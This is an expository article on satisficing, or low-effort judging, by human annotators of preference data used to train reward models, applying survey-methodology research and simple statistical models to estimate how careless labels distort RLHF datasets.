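# Satisficing annotators and the reliability of human preference data

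## Preference data and the idea of satisficing

Human preference data record which of two AI outputs a person judged better. Developers of language models collect them because much of what people want from a model, such as a clear explanation or a kind tone, has no correct answer that a program could check. The judges are mostly annotators, people paid to label data, and their work is repetitive. They read a prompt and two responses, choose one, and go on to the next pair. Some annotators sometimes choose without reading and weighing the responses as carefully as the choice requires. Since the late 1980s, survey researchers have studied the same habit in people answering questionnaires. They call it satisficing, which means giving an answer that is good enough to get by without doing all the thinking the question requires.

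### From one click to a trained model

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want a chatbot to use stored facts about them, used a typical interface for collecting preferences. Participants saw a prompt with Response A and Response B side by side and picked one of five answers, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". They could also add a note explaining their choice. One prompt, its two responses and the annotator's choice make up one comparison.

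In *Lecture 8* of his 2026 course on training language models, Nathan Lambert describes several annotation interfaces, including one with the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for its early Claude models. The scale has no midpoint, so annotators have to favor one response. Lambert says almost everyone reduces the ratings to two labels before training, "chosen" for one response and "rejected" for the other. A random click is then recorded the same way as a slight preference formed after five minutes of reading.

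Developers use the comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then gather comparisons and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores responses. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. Annotators don't need to look at the responses in this last step because the reward model scores them, applying whatever it has learned from the annotators' choices, whether good judgement or bad habits.

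The link between a click and a score is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The probability that a person prefers A is then

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The formula gives $7.39/(7.39+2.72)$, or about 0.73, so A should win about 73 of every 100 choices. With equal scores the probability is 0.5, and with a gap of 3 it is 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. For this reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, describes a reward model as a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device".

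Training uses the same formula to adjust the scores to fit the annotators' choices. The training program takes the reward model's current scores, calculates how probable the annotator's actual choice was under them, and shifts them to make that choice more probable. It does this by reducing a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability. If the annotator in the example chose A, the penalty is $-\ln 0.73$, or 0.31, and the scores move slightly further apart. If the annotator was not reading and clicked B, the penalty is 1.31 and the scores move towards each other. At that point in training, the careless label moves the scores about 2.7 times as much as a careful choice of A would have, because the size of the change is proportional to one minus the probability of the recorded choice.

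The Bradley-Terry formula allows for inconsistent annotators, since even the better response sometimes loses. But it assumes they are inconsistent mostly when two responses are nearly equal in quality, and rarely when one is far better. An annotator who has read neither response is as likely to choose the worse one when the gap is large as when it is small.

### What human comparisons are still for

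Human comparisons now compete with AI feedback, in which a language model does the judging, and with automatically checkable rewards, such as those for a correct answer in mathematics or a program that passes its tests. In a companion lecture on synthetic data, Lambert says the position of preference data is mixed because AI labels do about as well as human ones in academic work, but the leading laboratories guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 still lists "preference selection" among the tasks the company gives to crowd workers, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

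Open research mixes preference data from different sources. The training pool for the reward model in *RightDiff* (2026) contained about 109,000 pairs. Some came from HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which professional annotators compared responses and wrote out their reasons. Others came from a program that inserted bugs into working code and paired the broken version with the original.

Human choices are also used to evaluate automatic methods. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested AI judges against 6,858 votes in which users had picked the better of two AI-built websites. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) trained a model with automatic rewards, then asked three non-expert annotators to compare its pre- and post-training responses to 150 prompts. Low effort does a different kind of harm here, because it makes the measurement less accurate. If voters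 chose at random on one comparison in ten, a flawless AI judge could match only 95% of the votes on average, since half of the random votes would be right by luck.

Manning, which publishes Lambert's book on RLHF, describes human preference data as high in noise and low in bias, and AI preference data as the reverse. This is true of human data only if annotators' errors do not favour a particular kind of response. An annotator who picks at random adds noise, but one who saves effort by always picking the longer response adds bias, which more data of the same kind will not remove. So it matters how annotators save effort, which is the subject of the theory of satisficing.

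### Satisficing, from house prices to questionnaires

The idea of satisficing comes from the economist Herbert Simon. Economic theory in the 1950s assumed a person who knows every option, can work out what follows from each, and ranks all the results on one scale. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that there was no evidence that anyone made such calculations in a choice of any complexity. He proposed a simpler rule. Someone selling a house sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, treats every offer as either satisfactory or not, and takes the first satisfactory one. One could object that a rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but Simon replied that offers often come one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

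In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon described the general form of a rule he had already named satisficing. The decision maker forms an aspiration for how good an option should be, searches, and stops at the first option that meets it. The aspiration rises when good options are plentiful and falls when they are scarce. Simon did not mean the term as a criticism. From two middle-game chess positions, he estimated that a player looking only for a clearly winning line needs to examine fewer than 100 of the roughly $10^{24}$ variations the rules allow.

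Satisficing works differently for an annotator than for a seller waiting for offers. Both options are already on the annotator's screen, so the annotator searches for reasons to prefer one, and satisficing means stopping once a defensible choice has turned up. A seller who settles for a poor price loses his own money, but when an annotator settles for a poor reason, the harm falls on whoever trains a model on the label. A choice is "good enough" if it satisfies the annotator or gets past the checks.

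Survey researchers had already encountered this split. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin applied Simon's term to questionnaires in 1987, and Krosnick set out a full theory in 1991. The theory builds on the four-stage account of answering in Tourangeau and Rasinski's *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (1988). Eckman, Plank and Kreuter call the stages comprehension, retrieval, integration and mapping in *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (2024). The stages apply to a comparison roughly as follows.

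| Step | In a survey | In a comparison | What a low-effort annotator does instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Understand the question and the answer options | Understand the prompt and what the instructions mean by "better" | Skims the prompt and goes by a private idea of "better" |
| Retrieval | Search memory for whatever bears on the question | Read both responses through; recall or look up the facts needed to check them | Reads the opening lines and checks nothing |
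| Integration | Combine the material into one judgement | Weigh, say, an error in A against the clumsy wording of B | Lets the first visible difference decide |
| Mapping | Fit the judgement to one of the options | Pick the point on the scale that matches it | Clicks a safe or habitual point |

Retrieval differs most between the two settings. Survey respondents draw mostly on memory, while annotators draw mostly on what is on the screen, which takes more effort to read when responses are long. Survey research gives some reason to doubt that annotators read all of it. Eckman and colleagues cite eye-tracking work in which respondents did not read all the options in a list, and other studies in which they tended to skip instructions and not open definitions, especially when they believed they already understood the term.

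Krosnick, in *Survey Research* (1999), distinguishes weak from strong satisficing. In weak satisficing, the respondent goes through all four steps but does each less thoroughly, and so may take the first option that seems reasonable or agree with whatever the question asserts. In strong satisficing, the respondent skips retrieval and integration, looks to the wording for a cue to an answer that would seem acceptable, and picks arbitrarily if there is none. Typical results are "don't know", the same point on every rating scale, and what Krosnick called mental coin-flipping. Krosnick places both forms on a continuum from full effort to strong satisficing. Researchers often call the far end careless responding, where the content of the question hardly affects the answer.

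Satisficing theory helped make sense of conflicting research on whether the order of options affects answers. Some studies had found an advantage for early options, some for late ones and some for neither. Krosnick separated the studies in which people read the options themselves from those in which an interviewer read them aloud. Every order effect that researchers found in the first group favoured early options, while nearly all those in the second favoured late ones. He explained the written case by suggesting that people look for reasons to choose whichever option they are considering, and since most options on a questionnaire are reasonable, they soon find enough reasons to choose the first and stop looking. This explanation could also apply to annotators comparing two responses side by side, because two fluent responses from a language model are usually both reasonable.

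### When people satisfice

Krosnick's theory names three conditions: the task is hard, the respondent's ability is low, or the respondent's motivation is low. Difficulty covers obscure wording, heavy demands on memory and distraction. Ability covers general mental skill, practice in thinking about the topic, and having a judgement ready. Motivation depends on whether the topic matters to the person, whether the answers seem likely to be of use, and how tired the person is. In the 1991 version the conditions combine in a ratio, in which $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are weights:

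$$p(\text{satisficing}) = \frac{a_1(\text{task difficulty})}{a_2(\text{ability}) \times a_3(\text{motivation})}$$

This ratio can exceed 1, so it is better to read it as a statement of proportionality than as a literal probability. Because ability and motivation are multiplied, halving motivation doubles the tendency to satisfice, and halving ability as well quadruples it. If that is right, a harder task increases satisficing most among people who are already bored or struggling.

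The evidence that each condition matters separately is stronger than the evidence that they multiply. *Satisficing in Surveys* (Roberts, Gilbert, Allum and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 141 journal articles that compared answer quality between groups. Of the articles that examined task difficulty, 74% reported a significant effect, compared with 68% for motivation and 61% for ability. Sixty-four articles examined more than one condition and so could have tested how they combine, but only half of those reported a significant interaction. Order effects and "don't know" answers fitted the theory more consistently than agreeing with assertions or repeating one point on a scale. These counts of significant results do not show how large the effects were, and journals tend to favour positive findings.

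The review also shows that survey research has little to offer on some questions central to preference data. Only two of the 141 articles examined random answering, the most direct way to satisfice when there are two options and no "don't know". Only four examined incentives, so this literature offers little help on whether better pay makes annotators read more carefully.

### How far labelling is like a survey

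On the surface, labelling closely resembles answering a survey, since a person sees a question on a screen and clicks one of a fixed set of answers. Eckman and colleagues argue from this that the faults survey researchers know should also appear in training data. Most of their claims are hypotheses, but they point to an experiment in which changing the layout of a labelling task changed both the labels and the performance of the models trained on them, though the task was to label offensive tweets rather than preferences.

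A survey asks many different questions, whereas labelling repeats one task with new material. Annotators may get better with practice, or they may tire and put in less effort. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, suggest that repetition makes annotation even more prone to fatigue and boredom than surveys are. The evidence is thin. In one experiment, annotators flagged fewer tweets as offensive the later the tweets came, but the design made it impossible to tell why. Repetition does help whoever buys the data, because several hundred answers to the same question give a far better picture of a person's habits than one answer to each of forty questions.

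A survey also has a fixed number of questions, so a respondent who hurries still counts as one respondent. Labelling often continues until the worker stops, which lets a hurried annotator use the time saved to label more. Someone who spends one minute on each comparison produces four times as many labels per hour as someone who spends four minutes, so the least careful people may supply the most data unless the buyer caps each person's share.

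Survey respondents mostly answer questions about themselves, while labellers mostly judge something outside themselves, such as whether a photograph contains a bicycle. Comparisons fall in between. The annotator judges someone else's text, but, as Eckman and colleagues note, the aim is often to capture a personal opinion. Comparisons therefore involve the reading load of labelling and a long-standing problem in survey research, which is that nobody else can look up the right answer.

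This makes it hard to measure how much low-effort judging goes undetected. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of its 972 main judgements, for reasons including incomplete response pairs and failed attention checks, which are items that tell the reader which answer to give. When ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Random choice would have given about 50%. The disagreements may come from careless clicking, from responses too similar to separate, or from people changing their minds, and the agreement rate alone is not enough to distinguish these causes.

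It also determines which remedies carry over from surveys and crowdsourcing. As of 2024, Eckman and colleagues had not seen attention checks in labelling tasks. These checks are easy to borrow, but passing one shows only that the annotator read that item. Testing annotators on questions with known answers works well for labelling bicycles, but needs some substitute when the question is which of two poems is better. Shortening the task or making it easier requires no answer key, but only experiments on comparisons can show whether it leads annotators to weigh two responses more carefully.

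## How a low-effort annotator chooses between two responses

A questionnaire gives respondents several ways to save effort, but a comparison ends in a click on A or B however little the annotator has read. Low effort is therefore visible only over many comparisons, when an annotator's choices depend on something other than the quality of the responses.

### Survey habits in a comparison task

Straightlining is the habit from Eckman and colleagues' list of survey behaviors that applies most directly to comparison tasks. Respondents who straightline choose the option in the same position for every question, mostly in grids of questions that share one set of answers. A comparison task is in effect one long grid. An annotator who always clicks the left-hand response still picks the better one about half the time if the software places responses at random.

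A milder shortcut is to take the first acceptable response. The annotator reads A, finds it reasonable, and clicks it after a glance at B. This also favours one side, but the annotator moves on to B if A is bad, so obvious mistakes are rarer. Acquiescence, the habit of saying "yes" whatever the question, has no exact counterpart because a comparison is not a yes/no question. Its closest equivalents are probably leaving a preselected button unchanged and favouring the response that agrees with the user.

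Speeding means choosing a response too quickly to have read both. Two 300-word responses take about two and a half minutes to read at an ordinary 240 words a minute, so an annotator who chooses in ten seconds cannot have read both in full. Ten seconds may still be plenty if one response is in the wrong language.

Motivated misreporting occurs when survey respondents learn that "yes" brings follow-up questions and start answering "no". Annotators comparing responses have a similar incentive whenever one choice requires more work than another. If they have to explain only their strong preferences in writing, they can avoid the work by choosing "slightly better". Wang, Bukharin and colleagues removed this particular incentive in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an open dataset of comparisons, by asking for a reason with every choice.

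### Position

An annotator who does not weigh the responses can choose by a shortcut, a rule that replaces judgement. The easiest shortcut is to click the same side every time. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, looked for people who did this in four crowdsourced datasets. In one, 94 volunteers saw pairs of photographs and said which person was older. The researchers flagged 17 of them. Some had always clicked the same side, with tallies such as 63 left and 0 right, and others had nearly always done so, with tallies such as 191 to 9. In a task about which of two texts was harder to read, they flagged only 6 of 346 annotators. In an image-quality task, every flagged annotator who never varied had clicked left, which the researchers found was because the left button was the default.

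Xu and colleagues think the partial cases are people who judge normally when the difference is clear and default to one side when they are tired or the pair is confusing. Choosing one side more often does not prove that an annotator does this. In the reading task, two annotators both clicked left all six times, but one matched the overall ranking on five of the six comparisons and the other on three, and the method flagged only the second. Six comparisons are very little evidence about either annotator.

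There is only weak evidence that people comparing language-model responses generally favour one position. *Cheems* (2025), a project to build Chinese reward models, found no significant position preference among its human annotators. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which used data with randomised order, people preferred the second response almost exactly half the time, while one AI judge preferred it more than 60% of the time. In HelpSteer2-Preference, however, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the response read last may make a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Annotators also scored each response separately for helpfulness, and the second response led by a similar margin on those scores. That fits the second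 explanation, although screen order could have affected the helpfulness scores too.

Satisficing theory also does not settle which of the two responses should benefit from its position. Krosnick found that people favor early options when they read a list themselves, but in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019), people shown two answers chose the second more often. Position mattered more when more answers were visible, so two may be too few for a large effect.

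An even split between left and right choices across a whole dataset can hide annotators who always click the same side, because those who always click left and those who always click right cancel out. The volunteers flagged in the photograph task included both kinds. A buyer therefore needs a separate tally for each person. A stronger test is to show pairs again with the sides swapped, as *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) did with human judges. An annotator who clicks by side will then choose the other response.

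### Length and formatting

Annotators can see which response is longer before reading either, and longer responses are often better. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) examined nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and found that winning answers were about a fifth longer than losing ones. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found the same preference for length in comparisons of clinical answers, though the longer answers that won were not necessarily safer. The strength of this preference varies. Annotators working in Hindi for *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, preferred the longer response in 85.6% of judgements about relevance, while annotators for *Cheems* favoured longer responses when the difference in length was moderate and shorter ones when it was very large.

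All of this is correlation, and a longer answer may win because it is more complete. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the effect of length itself. A language model wrote legal work at three levels of quality, and practising lawyers preferred the better of two versions 66.9% of the time, but the better version was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons. Twelve of the lawyers later judged 300 of the same pairs again, after the model had rewritten the weaker text to be longer than the better one. Their preference for the better text fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

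Some of that fall may be legitimate, since the rewritten text had room for more analysis. In the original comparisons, the lawyers were about as likely to choose the better text when the length gap was small as when it was large, which suggests that they responded more to which text was longer than to how much longer it was. Their median time per comparison was 1.9 minutes. Based on the reported length gaps and ratios, the three texts for a typical task probably totalled about 4,000 words, which takes about 17 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Three comparisons at the median pace take under six minutes. This doesn't prove carelessness, because experienced lawyers skim well, but Yang and colleagues suggest that shortcuts such as favouring the longer text may explain part of the speed.

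Formatting is as easy to see as length. The Chatbot Arena voters also favoured bold type, lists and exclamation marks, though not emojis or links. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fitted a model to predict choices in Anthropic's public comparison data from 50 traits of the responses, and "is structured with clear, distinct sections" had one of the largest positive weights. Longer responses tend to have more lists and headings, so such studies cannot easily separate the effect of formatting from that of length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolates traits more cleanly by having a model rewrite a response to change one trait, such as vagueness, while keeping the length roughly the same.

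### Confident tone and agreement with the user

Noticing a response's tone takes some reading, but far less work than checking its facts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, a second rated their overall quality, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without instructions about tone, although the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness and quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68, but that alone doesn't show whether confidence raised the ratings or good answers sounded confident.

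Hosking and colleagues slipped in answers to the wrong prompt, and annotators rated them below the other answer more than 97% of the time, so they were not clicking at random. But spotting an answer about the wrong subject takes only a few seconds, compared with minutes to look up a claim. The result fits weak satisficing, in which annotators go through every step but do the slow one badly. Annotators rated answers on a scale, so the size of the effect may differ when people have to choose between two responses.

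Agreement with the user is also easy to judge, because the annotator only has to compare the response with the opinion in the prompt. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and found that responses matching the user's views were more likely to be preferred. The study tracked explicit and implicit agreement as separate traits, but reports that its estimates for each may be unreliable because the two were hard to separate. The annotators in that dataset had held the conversations themselves, so any agreement they rewarded was with their own opinions, and a careful person might reward it as well.

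Most of this evidence shows which responses people choose, but not why. Annotators' choices would look the same whether they had considered the responses and preferred long, tidy, confident answers or had failed to read them. To attribute the preference to low effort, a study would have to vary effort, for instance by tiring annotators or giving them less time, and see whether the preference grows. The experiments on length and tone varied only the text.

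### Two models of inattention

Two simple models describe what low effort does to a set of labels. In the coin-flip model, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out in *How Humans Help LLMs*, an annotator gives full attention to a share η of comparisons, the effort rate, and guesses on the rest. If a careful annotator would choose A with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{choose A}) = \eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

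With $p = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.7$, this gives $0.63 + 0.15 = 0.78$. Guessing pulls every preference towards an even split by the same factor, since $P - \tfrac12 = \eta\,(p - \tfrac12)$. It never turns a majority for A into a majority for B, so with enough labels the better response still gets the majority. For simplicity, the model assumes that η is the same for every comparison. This is probably false, because attention is likely to drop on long responses and late in the day.

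In the shortcut model, the inattentive share always follows a rule:

$$P(\text{choose A}) = \eta p + (1-\eta)\,s$$

Here $s$ is 1 when the rule picks A and 0 when it picks B. If the rule is to choose the longer response and B is longer, then with $p = 0.6$ and $\eta = 0.7$ the probability of choosing A is 0.42, so the majority choice changes from A to B. This happens whenever the rule picks the worse response and $p$ is below $1/(2\eta)$, which is 0.71 here. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) presents a related model, factorBT, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to account for irrelevant influences on the worker, such as screen position. It produced more accurate rankings from real crowdsourced data than earlier models did.

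*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant in which low effort flattens the Bradley-Terry curve. The model multiplies the gap between the two scores by a number between 0 and 1, so the annotator behaves as if the responses were closer in quality than they are. This annotator misses small differences in quality but, unlike a coin-flipper, still gets the obvious cases right, which suits weak satisficing. The table gives the probability of choosing the better response under each model, with the effort rate or the multiplier set to 0.7.

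| Annotator | Score gap of 1 | Score gap of 3 | Score gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully careful | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Coin-flip | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Less steep curve | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Shortcut, rule picks the better response | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Shortcut, rule picks the worse response | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

On close pairs, the coin-flip and the flatter curve are almost indistinguishable. Only lopsided pairs separate them.

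As a running example, suppose 100 annotators label 200 comparisons each, with an average effort rate of 0.7. Of their 20,000 labels, 14,000 are careful and 6,000 are not. If the 6,000 are coin-flips, about 3,000 will be the reverse of the careful judgement, which is a flip rate (ε) of 15%. If the 6,000 instead all go to the longer response, and careful judgement would favour the longer response 60% of the time, only 2,400 are wrong, a flip rate of 12%. But all of those errors favour length, so this dataset could well be worse to train on despite having fewer errors.

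The average also hides differences between annotators. If 100 annotators each make 200 comparisons, an effort rate of 0.7 could mean that everyone stops paying attention on 60 of them, or that 70 people are careful throughout and 30 never read anything. The second case is much easier to fix, because the buyer can find the 30 and remove them.

Under the shortcut model, some of the lawyers' judgements simply went to the longer text, so reversing the lengths would change those judgements and no others. The fall of 26.7 points is then an estimate of their share (95% range 11 to 41 points). That puts the effort rate at about 0.73 and implies that careful judgements favoured the better text about 60% of the time. But these results can't confirm the model, because the same percentages would appear if every lawyer read every word and gave length some weight.

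### What else looks like low effort

An annotator who often disagrees with colleagues may be careful but have different tastes. Repeated comparisons help tell this apart from low effort, since a person with unusual but settled preferences will choose the same way twice and a coin-flipper often won't. Checking against an expert helps less, especially when careful people disagree. On a pair where 90% of careful people prefer A, a fully careful annotator matches a careful expert 82% of the time in the coin-flip model, and an annotator with an effort rate of 0.7 matches 72% of the time. On a pair that splits careful people 60 to 40, the figures are 52% and 51%, so the check barely distinguishes the two annotators.

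Some annotators disagree because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Both can be consistent, so repeating the comparison will not reveal the difference, but asking them what they took the word to mean might. Labels alone also cannot distinguish an annotator who always picks the longer response out of laziness from one who reads both responses and prefers detail. The data's buyer would have to pad a response with empty sentences and see which of them still chooses it.

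Annotators who try but lack expertise should make most of their mistakes on unfamiliar subjects and do well on easy pairs, unlike annotators who choose at random. They may also spend a long time on the comparisons they get wrong. But if low effort makes annotators less sensitive to quality differences rather than random, a lazy expert and a diligent novice would make similar mistakes, since both would get the obvious cases right and miss the subtle ones. Reading times might still distinguish them, unless the lazy expert leaves the page open while doing something else. Krosnick's theory also predicts that low effort and lack of expertise will often occur together, since low ability is one of the conditions that lead people to satisfice.

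Non-attitudes are answers from people who have no opinion on the question. The political scientist Philip Converse described them in 1964, after finding that the same people's answers to several political questions were only weakly correlated from one interview to the next. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues found what they consider non-attitudes in ratings of chatbot responses. One annotator rated the same ordinary greeting, given in reply to a user's "Hello", on three occasions and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100, although such an exchange gives an annotator little to have a preference about.

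If an annotator is erratic on greetings and steady on everything else, the content is a more likely cause than inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and judge clear cases consistently, which suggests that inattention is not the whole explanation. An agreement rate alone cannot show how much of the inconsistency comes from inattention and how much from having no settled answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* gives the probability that two labels of the same pair agree as $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\eta(1-\delta)$, where η is the share of comparisons the annotator attends to and δ is the share of those on which the annotator has no settled answer and in effect guesses. An annotator who attends to 70% of comparisons and always has a firm view scores 0.85, as does one who attends to all of them but has no view on 30%. Higher pay might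 improve the first annotator's labels but would not improve the second's.

Deliberate sabotage should be the easiest to recognise. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work that distinguishes spammers, who label at random, from malicious annotators, who give the wrong label most of the time. On 50 pairs with a clear winner, someone who guesses will get about half right and has less than a 1% chance of getting 16 or fewer right. A score that low suggests that the annotator can tell which response is better and is choosing the other one. It could also come from someone who misread which button is which, or who always picks the shorter response, so it makes sense to ask the annotator before accusing them.

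A more cautious saboteur, who reads every pair and reverses a random 15% of their choices, would have the same choice probabilities as an honest annotator who flips a coin on 30% of comparisons. If $p$ is the probability of choosing A without any reversals or coin flips, the saboteur chooses A with probability $0.85p + 0.15(1-p) = 0.7p + 0.15$, and so does the honest annotator.

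## How much low effort is in existing preference datasets

Developers seldom publish enough information to calculate a rate of low effort. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, note that many papers do not describe their annotation process at all. Estimates therefore rely on how often people answer surveys carelessly, how often annotators agree with each other or contradict themselves, and how many labels a program flags as suspicious. These measures are indirect, and each also reflects something other than low effort.

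### Careless answers in surveys

Meade and Craig (2012) gave undergraduates a long survey for course credit and classed about 10% to 12% of them as careless. They compared several ways of detecting carelessness, including trick items, response times and the consistency of answers. They found both random and non-random carelessness, which different methods detected. SIOP's *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (2025), a white paper from a society of organisational psychologists, estimates that 5% to 15% of survey responses show notable low effort and that far more people are careless for only part of a survey.

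These figures are shares of people, and the share of low-effort labels in a dataset can be different. Suppose 12% of annotators flip a coin on every comparison and the rest are always careful. If everyone labels the same number, the effort rate is 0.88 and the flip rate is 6%. If the coin-flippers work four times as fast and the buyer doesn't cap the number of labels per person, they supply 35% of the labels and the flip rate is nearly 18%. The survey figures may also be too high or too low for annotators. Annotators who can lose paid work have more reason to be careful than students earning course credit, but their task is also more repetitive.

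The share of bogus respondents depends heavily on where they are recruited. Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020) compared more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, a Pew Research Center study. They counted respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, said they lived outside the United States, gave several answers unrelated to the question, or approved of everything. The share was 7% on a crowdsourcing platform, 4% to 6% in three opt-in panels, where people sign themselves up, and 1% in two panels that recruit from random samples of home addresses. These figures don't measure how common low effort is, because the definition includes fraud and misses people who answer thoughtlessly without doing any of these things.

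For preference data, the way the bogus respondents skewed the results is more useful to know than how many there were. Their answers leaned positive rather than being random. Of those flagged, 78% approved of Donald Trump's performance as president and 84% approved of the Obamacare health care law, a combination of views that few Americans hold. Some wrote "Great product" whatever the question. Kennedy and colleagues randomised the order of the options in a follow-up experiment and concluded that these people were seeking out the positive answer, not just taking the first one.

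When Pew Research Center removed the bogus respondents, who made up 7% of the crowdsourced sample, Trump's approval fell from 35% to 31%. If they had chosen between approval and disapproval at random, they would have raised the figure by only a little over one point. Removing them hardly changed the results for questions with no positive answer. In two of the opt-in panels, it made no difference to which party people trusted more on the economy.

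In comparisons, which have no "approve" button, the counterpart of this habit is careless annotators all favouring the same visible feature. If 7% of annotators always choose the longer response and the others choose it half the time, the longer response wins 53.5% of comparisons.

Careless answers distort estimates of rare opinions most. According to Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud*, 20% of respondents under 30 in one opt-in poll agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew found 3% with a randomly recruited sample. If bogus respondents who agreed with the statement account for the whole gap, they made up about 18% of the young people in the opt-in poll. The same thing happens with nearly unanimous comparisons. If careful people decide a pair 97 to 3 and a fifth of the labels are coin flips, the worse response's share rises from 3% to about 12%. Four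 out of five votes for it are then careless, so a researcher looking for unusual tastes in such a dataset will mostly find careless labels.

These base rates may already be out of date. Kennedy and colleagues ran their surveys in 2019, when AI-generated answers were hardly a problem, but a recent Pew codebook for sorting open-ended answers includes a category for probable AI text. Pew Research Center (2026) has also returned to the subject, comparing three ways to remove bogus respondents.

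### Published agreement rates

The figure developers publish most often is the agreement rate. OpenAI reported that the labellers for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The figure usually cited for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, is 63%, but it measures agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers.

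More recent figures are no higher. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people on the crowdsourcing site Prolific to judge pairs from HH-RLHF, and their choices matched the published labels 56.1% of the time. The 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is how often participants agreed with their own choices from three days before. These figures can't be used to rank how careful the annotators were, because the people, the pairs and the kind of agreement all differ.

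Wu also tested whether annotators notice when someone reverses their choice. On four of about 20 comparisons, the page that asked participants to justify their choice showed them the response they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as their choice. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped-in response as "specific and accurate" although it described Lucifer as a planet.

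The original choices may still have been careful. The justification page showed one response with no A or B label, and a person can weigh two unfamiliar texts properly and forget a minute later which was which. Some of the justifications described the response that the participant had actually chosen. But the experiment weakens the common reassurance that a sensible written reason indicates a considered choice, because the reason is only evidence that the annotator read the response on the justification page.

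### What effort rates fit a given agreement rate

The coin-flip model makes it possible to work out how much an agreement rate reveals about effort. It gives each annotator a probability $P = \tfrac12 + \eta(p-\tfrac12)$ of choosing A, where $p$ is a careful person's probability. Two such annotators agree when both choose A or both choose B, which has probability

$$P^2 + (1-P)^2 = \tfrac12 + 2\left(P-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

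Substituting for $P$ and averaging over all the pairs in the dataset gives

$$\text{agreement} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\eta^2\,E\!\left[(2p-1)^2\right]$$

The last term measures how one-sided careful judgement is, from 0 if careful people always split evenly to 1 if they are unanimous on every pair. The agreement rate depends only on the product of this term and $\eta^2$, so disagreement among careful people lowers it in the same way as inattention.

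| How careful people split on each pair | Effort rate 1 | Effort rate 0.85 | Effort rate 0.7 | Effort rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 0 | 100% | 86% | 75% | 63% |
| 90 to 10 | 82% | 73% | 66% | 58% |
| 80 to 20 | 68% | 63% | 59% | 55% |
| 60 to 40 | 52% | 51% | 51% | 51% |

For InstructGPT's 73%, the product has to be 0.46. If careful people never disagreed, the effort rate would be about 0.68. If every labeller paid full attention, careful people would have to split about 84 to 16 on a typical pair, which is plausible for responses written by the same model. Any effort rate from about 0.68 to 1 therefore fits the 73%, so the flip rate could be anywhere from 0 (a clean dataset) to 16% (a rather bad one).

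When two annotators differ in effort, the product of their effort rates replaces $\eta^2$. If Anthropic's researchers were fully attentive, their 63% agreement with the crowdworkers means that the crowdworkers' effort rate times the one-sidedness term is 0.26, so the crowdworkers' effort rate could be anything from 0.26 upwards.

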